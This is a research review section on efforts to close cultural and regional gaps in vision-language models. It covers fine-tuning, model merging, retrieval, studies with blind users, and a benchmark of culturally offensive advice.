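CVQA is a better test of transfer because local people wrote its questions and took many of its pictures. After the full training, LLaVA-1.5 7B improved on most countries, by 7% on average. Even if that means seven percentage points, the gain is about a fifth of the 33 points on CultureVerse. It would raise LLaVA from the 49.6% that Romero and colleagues measured to about 57%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o. The training does seem to transfer, but much less than the CultureVerse results suggest.

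### Training questions from a knowledge base

More data of a similar kind did not produce a much larger gain. In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) generated 22 million questions from Wikidata, the database of structured facts that supports Wikipedia. They selected people, places, foods and other things linked to 42 countries and collected pictures of them from Wikimedia Commons. They used templates to turn each fact into a question and answer in up to 39 languages. A language model rewrote these to read naturally without naming the thing in the picture, and a VLM discarded pictures that did not match.

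The team trained Pangea-7B, a multilingual open-weight VLM, on 18 million of these questions, plus almost six million ordinary ones to preserve its general skills. Its general scores dropped by 2% to 3% early in training and then recovered. Training took 720 GPU-hours, or thirty days on a single Nvidia H100.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CVQA, cultural questions | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| MaRVL, cultural concepts | 78.7 | 80.3 |
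| ALM-Bench, cultural questions | 59.9 | 63.5 |
| MERLIN, naming people, places and things | 66.0 | 81.1 |
| M3Exam, school exams | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| MaXM, general questions | 53.3 | 53.9 |
| XM100, captions | 29.7 | 36.9 |

Nyandwi and colleagues report an average gain of five points, but much of it came from MERLIN. Scores on the three cultural tests rose by 2.5 points on average. MERLIN is the test most like the training data, since every training item came with a question asking what the picture shows. On ALM-Bench, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 71.8% on heritage, but by less than 1% on festivals and about 2% on religion. Wikidata records where a person was born or which religion a shrine belongs to, but has little on what people do at a festival or why.

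The team kept Pangea's image encoder frozen and trained only the connecting network and the language model. The encoder is a version of CLIP, so it learned from English captions. Because the 15-point gain in naming things came without changing the encoder, the encoder must already have distinguished many of these things well enough, and the model lacked the link from the picture to the name. A better encoder might still have produced larger gains.

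Languages with little web text gained most on ALM-Bench, including Sinhala (15.0 points), Irish (9.1) and Amharic (5.3), while Norwegian lost half a point. Seventeen languages that were not in the new data gained 3.3 points on average, ranging from 11.1 for Scots Gaelic to 0.4 for Filipino, with 4.3 for Yoruba and 0.7 for Shona. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that the model learned to connect the same thing across languages. Their dataset still has the skew that the audits found. They note that richer countries such as Japan have more pictures and entries, which may favour the cultures that models already handle best.

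### Training on norms that are not in the test

Yerukola and colleagues avoided the overlap between training and test that weakens the CultureVerse result. They took social norms from a collection extracted from web text, had GPT-4o remove any that appeared in their test, and made pictures of the rest with an image generator not used for the test. Each of the 64,288 training pictures came with a written explanation of the behaviour and its meaning, and no person checked them.

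After this training, Qwen3-VL 4B classified both pictures correctly in 27.7% of the pairs, up from 14.9%. The 8B version improved from 19.6% to 26.7%, and both overtook Gemini 3 Flash. The 4B model gained 15 to 25 points in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa but only 8 to 11 in Europe, so the regional gap narrowed. Argentina was the only country where accuracy fell, by 11.5 points.

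This result is better evidence for missing data than the CultureVerse result, although some of the gain comes from a change in how the model labels scenes. The 4B model's score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 41.3 to 62.6 on neutral behaviour and from 12.1 to 29.8 on offensive behaviour, but only from 59.7 to 60.5 on culturally meaningful behaviour. Before training, the model probably labelled too many ordinary scenes as meaningful. Correcting this raises scores without teaching the model any particular Indian or Kenyan norm.

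More pictures alone would not be enough. In a separate experiment without extra training, Yerukola and colleagues replaced each picture with the written description used to produce or find it. The best model, GPT-5.2, still classified only 45.3% of the pairs correctly, so much of the difficulty lies in judging the behaviour rather than seeing it.

Developers can also edit a model to correct one concept at a time, as Nikandrou and colleagues did in their experiments. The edited model could not connect the new names it had learned to facts, and its performance fell quickly as they applied edits one after another. This rules out the tested methods for the thousands of concepts that a neglected region would need.

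### Adapting a model to one region

A developer who serves one region may accept some loss elsewhere. In *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026) try to keep that loss small with a method they call GG-EZ, tested on Southeast Asia. They first collected pictures and questions from the region and kept those that an automatic quality model scored highly. They also translated general training questions from English into nine languages. Then they fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on the material and merged the result with the original model. Merging averages the two models' parameters:

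$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \beta\,\theta_{\text{regional}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, each parameter moves a tenth of the way from its original value to its fine-tuned one. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first column averages CVQA and WorldCuisines, a food test, over all countries, and the other three cover only Southeast Asia.

| Model | All countries | SEA-VQA | WorldCuisines | CVQA |
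|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 | 63.5 | 41.0 | 60.1 | 67.8 |
| Merged, $\beta=0.05$ | 64.3 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 69.5 |
| Merged, $\beta=0.1$ | 64.4 | 61.7 | 60.2 | 69.5 |
| Merged, $\beta=0.5$ | 56.7 | 59.5 | 51.4 | 62.6 |
| Fine-tuned, not merged | 42.1 | 41.9 | 48.6 | 36.2 |

Fine-tuning alone lowered the model's worldwide average by 21 points and cut its CVQA score for the region it had trained on by nearly half. Keeping only a tenth of the change from fine-tuning did not lower the worldwide average and raised the regional average by 7.5 points.

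Nearly seven of those 7.5 points come from SEA-VQA, a test of questions about the region. Scores on food questions did not improve, and the CVQA gain for Southeast Asia (1.7 points) was about the same as for all countries (1.6). The unmerged model scored 41.9% on SEA-VQA, almost the same as the original, yet mixing in 5% of its weights added 20 points. New knowledge seems an unlikely explanation, since the unmerged model was trained on all the new data and did not show the gain. A small change in how the model responds to that test's questions is more plausible, although the unmerged model may have learned the facts and lost the ability to answer.

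With $\beta=0.1$, the average human rating for the region rose from 2.09 to 2.22, but the rating for general use fell from 2.54 to 2.42. Ratings improved for Vietnamese, Thai, Filipino and Malay, but fell from 2.15 to 2.07 for Indonesian, the region's largest language. The two worldwide tests consist of cultural questions, so they cannot show any loss in skills such as reading charts.

Cultural data sometimes made the model worse. When Cahyawijaya and colleagues tried the Southeast Asian part of Nyandwi and colleagues' Wikidata questions, the fine-tuned model scored 41.9% on regional understanding with the open-ended version and 21.6% with the multiple-choice version. Adding the region's food questions from WorldCuisines cut performance by 42%, perhaps because they narrowed the model's focus. Using only a fifth of the translated general questions cut it by 70%. This is hard to reconcile with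 Liu and colleagues' finding that a twentieth of their data was nearly enough, unless much of what their models learned was specific to their own test.

### Looking things up

Retrieval supplies missing facts without changing the model. A search program finds text that seems relevant to the picture and adds it to the prompt. *RAVENEA* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CVQA questions with 17 models. Annotators judged 18,680 pairs of a picture and an English Wikipedia article, marking whether the article was about the same country, the same topic and something visible in the picture. The team trained CLIP on these judgements to find relevant articles. CLIP's first choice was relevant 72% of the time, up from 61%. The models then received the first 256 words of that article.

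| Model | Without article | With article |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 37.8 | 69.4 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 42.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52.6 | 69.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 62.7 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| InternVL3 78B | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.6 | 86.1 |
| Average of all 17 | 67.1 | 73.3 |

The first three models in the table account for about 70% of the average gain. Large models' scores hardly changed, probably because these models had already learned most of what Wikipedia contains. The benefit for the others depends on the articles' content. In a control with 12 of the models, articles about unrelated countries lowered the average from 66.0% to 60.6%, while the retrieved articles raised it to 71.2%.

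Retrieval did not remove the regional gap. Most models still did markedly worse on Nigeria and Indonesia than on the other countries, and Li and colleagues report diminishing returns for Indonesia. The percentages imply a test of about 209 questions, or some 30 per country, so the scores for single countries are rough. The gap may persist because retrieval helps only when the search finds something useful, and English Wikipedia has less useful material on the places models already know least about. When a keyword search gathered ten candidate articles per picture, annotators judged 70% of them relevant for Korea, 54% for India, 41% for Indonesia and 34% for Nigeria.

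Even a relevant article may not contain the answer. For a question about the name of the square beside a cathedral in Oviedo, Spain, the retrieved text lists buildings from the early ninth century, including Oviedo's cathedral. This might help a model recognise the city, but probably not the square.

*M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions using all of CVQA and WorldCuisines. Retrieval based on the picture and the question together helped small models, but large ones did as well or better without it. Searching with a caption of the picture gave lower scores than no retrieval. These conditions were favourable to retrieval, because the team had used the correct answers as search terms when assembling the collection of articles. Accuracy also dropped when the instructions or the supporting text were in a language other than English. A Nigerian or Indonesian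 source in the local language, which might cover what Wikipedia leaves out, would therefore help less than the same text in English. Neither study let the models search the open web, so a chatbot with a search tool might do better.

### What each repair requires

Four of the studies report results on CVQA, although they used different models and different subsets of its questions.

| Study | Data | Work by people | Computing | Change on CVQA |
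|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 196,673 questions, mostly by GPT-4o | Ten annotators, to check the test | One pass on four GPUs | 7% on average |
| Nyandwi and colleagues | 18 million questions from Wikidata | Very little | 720 GPU-hours | +2.2 points |
| Cahyawijaya and colleagues | Regional data and translations into nine languages | Native speakers, to rate answers | Further training of a 27B model | +1.6 points |
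| Li and colleagues | Wikipedia and 18,680 labelled pairs | Trained annotators, to label pairs | At most two GPUs, plus a search for every question | +6.2 points on average |

Retrieval is the cheapest way to improve a small model, and a developer can add articles about a place without retraining it. Fine-tuning on generated questions costs more and may damage the model in ways that only broad testing would reveal. None of these methods has yet raised a strong model's score by more than a couple of points on questions that outsiders wrote.

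Local people contributed little of the material. They mostly checked tests, rated answers or labelled articles, while the facts came from GPT-4o, Wikidata and Wikipedia. Only the Southeast Asian project drew on a picture collection built by a regional research community. These attempts therefore rely on sources with much the same gaps as the original training data. Li and colleagues suggest using collections curated by museums, libraries and archives instead, but did not test any.

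## Evidence from users and everyday tasks

Benchmarks measure how often a model is wrong, but errors do harm only when people rely on them. Blind people rely on VLMs more than most users do, because they use them to identify what is in front of them and often cannot check the answers. Their reports are the most direct evidence that cultural errors affect people. Other studies test whether models can identify gifts or garments that would cause offence in a particular country. The test questions resemble everyday requests, but researchers wrote them and nobody acted on the answers.

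### What blind people report

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people in the United States in autumn 2023 about errors in apps that read text and describe scenes through a phone camera. A participant whose native language is Khmer owned a T-shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a crowned dancer from Cambodian tradition. Microsoft's Seeing AI app described the dancer as an animal. Another participant could not read Korean text with either of two apps. A third tried to read a Quran with Arabic and English side by side, and Seeing AI missed the English as well as the Arabic, apparently because the Arabic interfered. A fourth, who shopped at a small Mexican grocery, could spend six minutes finding the barcode on a drink, and then the app would not recognise it.

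These people lost time, information or dignity, but the interviews are weak evidence about VLMs. All 26 participants used Seeing AI, which relied mainly on older image-recognition programs at the time, and only seven used Be My AI, an app based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The grocery problem probably came from a gap in a product database rather than a failure to interpret a picture. Interviews also cannot show how common such errors are.

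The owner of the T-shirt caught the mistake because they knew what was in the wardrobe. Other participants described similar checks, such as shaking a tin, feeling a package, asking a sighted person or comparing two apps. They learned how far to trust an app by trying it on things they already knew. These checks work worst for unfamiliar things, where users most need the app to be right.

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, measured how often a newer model errs in daily use. They built an app on GPT-4o and gave it to 20 blind or low-vision people for two weeks. The participants made 551 diary entries, each with a photograph, and asked 626 follow-up questions. The app's first descriptions were nearly always accurate, averaging 2.9 out of 3. But 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong, and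 it declined to answer another 10.8%. About a third of its answers on text and graphics contained an error, including some wrong medication doses. Participants still rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 on average.

The researchers recruited all participants through a San Francisco charity and did not break the errors down by culture, so the study cannot show whether accuracy differs by region. Participants trusted the app even though about one in five of its answers was wrong. If the error rate were higher for Ethiopian groceries than for American ones, an Ethiopian user might not notice.

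Research with blind people outside the United States has begun, but with other aims. Pearson, Morrison and Jones had seven users of object-recognition apps in India keep a diary for a week and then interviewed them. The study examined how the apps fit into social life, not how accurately they recognise Indian things. Gesu India et al. (2026) introduced ORBIT-India, a dataset for "teachable" recognisers, which learn a user's own belongings from examples. They point out that models trained on sighted people's pictures often do worse for blind users, whose photographs tend to be dark, blurred or badly framed. Darkness and partly hidden objects were also associated with CLIP's errors on low-income homes in Dollar Street. A blind person in a poor household may therefore face both difficulties at once, though this is a guess that has not been tested.

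### Captions for blind people's photographs

*Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations* (Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 60 people with impaired vision about whether they want cultural information in image captions. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness 4.1 and its importance 3.9 on average. They also tended to prefer short captions, which leave little room for cultural information. The team recruited them on Prolific, a website for paid surveys, by selecting people without normal or corrected vision, so many may have had partial sight and may not depend on captions as a blind person does.

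The team then looked for cultural content in VizWiz, a collection of photos taken by blind people and their questions about them. It hired 165 people to find photos related to their own culture and suggest better captions, and kept the 324 photos, from 60 cultures, that at least two people had chosen. More than 96% of the annotators proposed a more culturally specific caption, although the instructions had invited them to.

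Six models from 2024 or earlier captioned the pictures. Crowdworkers then judged the captions of 100 pictures while imagining that they were describing each one to a visually impaired friend. They rated more than 90% of the captions by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as accurate, but fewer than half of those by BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two older open-weight models. They still preferred human-written captions with cultural details to those of every model.

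Asking for culturally aware captions lowered GPT-4o's score for matching the wording of the human captions from 99.8 to 72.8, but the raters preferred the culturally prompted captions for four of the six models. The automatic score probably penalised longer captions. Some of the added text was uninformative, such as stock phrases about a drink hinting at its cultural origin.

GPT-4o and Gemini could name Japanese mochi, Indian papad and Korean kimchi, partly because they could read the packaging in several scripts. They had more trouble with money, historical figures and paintings. The study's clearest sign of a regional difference is that they confused Bahraini, Jordanian and Egyptian banknotes but handled Western and Asian ones well. Paying for things is an everyday task for blind people, but a shopper in Amman already knows that the note is Jordanian and needs to know its value, and the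 study did not count errors in value separately.

Karamolegkou and colleagues do not report accuracy by region, and their average of about five pictures per culture would be too few to do so. Their results may also be too favourable to the models, because they tested only captions. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, GPT-4o's descriptions were also accurate, and most problems arose when people asked about details.

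### Advice that would cause offence

A model can recognise the objects in a picture and still give advice that embarrasses the user. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with CROSS, a benchmark of requests about shopping, meals and outings in 16 countries. For example, two of the requests seem harmless without their pictures. In one, the user wants a gift for a colleague's housewarming in Iran, where alcohol is illegal, and asks where to buy the glass items in the picture, which are wine glasses. In the other, the user asks where to buy a woman's black outfit for a costume party in Japan, and the picture shows clothes reserved for mourning.

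The researchers wrote 321 such requests from norms that people from a range of countries had checked. GPT-4o added two English variants of each and translated the originals into the countries' languages, for a total of 1,284. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and its scores on 100 of them correlated strongly with those of human experts (0.70 to 1.00, depending on the measure). "Awareness" means that the model recognises the norm in its answer, and "compliance" means that its advice is consistent with the norm. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed on the larger and easier of the benchmark's two parts.

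| Model | Awareness, English | Awareness, local language | Compliance, English | Compliance, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8 | 50.4 | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7 | 39.4 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.1 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.3 | 13.5 | 25.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 17.6 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 13.6 |
| Pangea-7B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 13.4 | 11.8 |
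| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 2.9 | 6.3 | 25.6 | 40.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 21 models, gave advice that broke the norm in 39% of English requests and 48% of local-language requests. GPT-4o did so in about three quarters of both. The abstract reports the best compliance score as 37.73%, but that is Gemini's score for explaining the norms. On the harder part, where some norms apply only to a region within a country, Gemini's compliance in English was 42.5% and GPT-4o's was 7.1%.

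Compliance scores can be misleading on their own. The smallest Qwen model matched GPT-4o on compliance in English and beat it in the local languages, although it hardly ever recognised a norm. Qiu and colleagues inspected its answers and found that it had failed to recognise what was in the pictures, so it made no specific suggestions that could offend.

The lower scores in local languages matter less than they seem to. Most people who would ask in Japanese where to buy mourning clothes for a costume party already know that wearing them there would be inappropriate. Visitors and people buying gifts for foreign colleagues are the most likely to be harmed by such advice, and they would probably ask in their own language. CROSS therefore measures a risk for outsiders more than a failure to serve local people, though most of the regional gap concerns that failure.

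Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on questions about Saudi Arabia, Japan and Nigeria and worst on those about Mexico, France and Indonesia. This order does not favour the West, but the test has no questions about the United States or Britain, so it cannot properly compare the West with other regions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that Saudi Arabia and Japan are better represented in training data, but they did not measure this.

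The mix of questions may explain part of the order. All of Saudi Arabia's requests come from the easier part of CROSS, while two thirds of France's come from the harder one. If the ranking combines both parts, a country with average results on each and France's mix would have a compliance score of

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 60.6+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 42.5\approx 48.5$$

compared with 60.6 for a country with Saudi Arabia's mix. France's requests are also based on only nine originals. The mix does not explain Indonesia's low place, because its share of harder requests is about the same as Japan's and Nigeria's.

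Some answers flagged a norm without explaining it. For Nigeria, Brazil, Iran, Egypt and Morocco, Gemini's awareness score was at least 40 points higher than its score for explaining the norm's meaning or origin. A traveller who gets such an answer can avoid the mistake but learns little about the reason for the norm.

### Missing knowledge or missing caution

Fine-tuning results hint at the cause of these failures. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o turn CVQA questions into scenarios with a hidden cultural mistake and write model answers, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the text without pictures. Its compliance rose from 25.6% to over 80% in the best case. Training on scenarios about countries not in CROSS also produced large gains, while training on ordinary CVQA questions about other countries did little. The model cannot have picked up Saudi etiquette from material about other countries, so it had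 probably already learned many of the norms but was not checking for them.

The same training hardly helped the small InternVL2.5 models, whose CVQA scores were almost 30 points below GPT-4o's. Qiu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training works only if a model already has a base of cultural knowledge. Knowledge alone is not enough, since Pangea-7B does well on CVQA but scored near the bottom on CROSS. A shortage of data could therefore explain the failures of weak models better than those of strong ones.

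The gains may be overstated. GPT-4o wrote the training answers to satisfy the same four measures it later used to grade the test. Every request in CROSS also contains a cultural mistake, so a model that warned about everything would score well. A traveller warned about every harmless gift would soon ignore the warnings. Such a model would not score well on NormViz, which also includes harmless scenes.

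### Shops, schools and moderation

Nobody seems to have published a field study comparing a VLM's errors across regions in commerce, tourism, education or content moderation. The Mexican grocery comes closest to a documented case in commerce, but it involved one customer and an older kind of app. The shopping and travel requests in CROSS are simulations. GPT-4o, not users, assigned the scores on which Qiu and colleagues base their claim that respecting norms is key to user satisfaction. They cite a correlation of 0.93 across countries between compliance and helpfulness scores, which does not measure users' satisfaction.

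*KSAFE-MM* (2026) tests how models respond to unsafe requests in a Korean setting. It adapts an existing safety benchmark by replacing cultural references with Korean ones, such as the royal tombs of the Silla kingdom, and editing the pictures to match. It also adds risks specific to Korean society. Because the benchmark covers only one country, it cannot show whether safeguards fail more often in Korea than elsewhere.

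Simulation scores may also understate how poorly models do in practice. Bagheri Nezhad cites a 2025 study in which language-model agents showed much weaker cultural and social awareness when they browsed live websites than in simpler tests. An agent that buys a gift has to find the product, notice any cultural problem with it and act on that, and may have nobody to review the choice.

Testing directly whether the gap affects users would not be especially difficult. Researchers could repeat the two-week diary study with blind people in, say, Phnom Penh and San Francisco and compare the error rates. If 22% of answers were wrong in one city and 32% in the other, about 300 questions from each would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice, the study would need somewhat more questions, because those from the same person resemble each other. In the original study, 20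 participants in San Francisco asked 626 questions.
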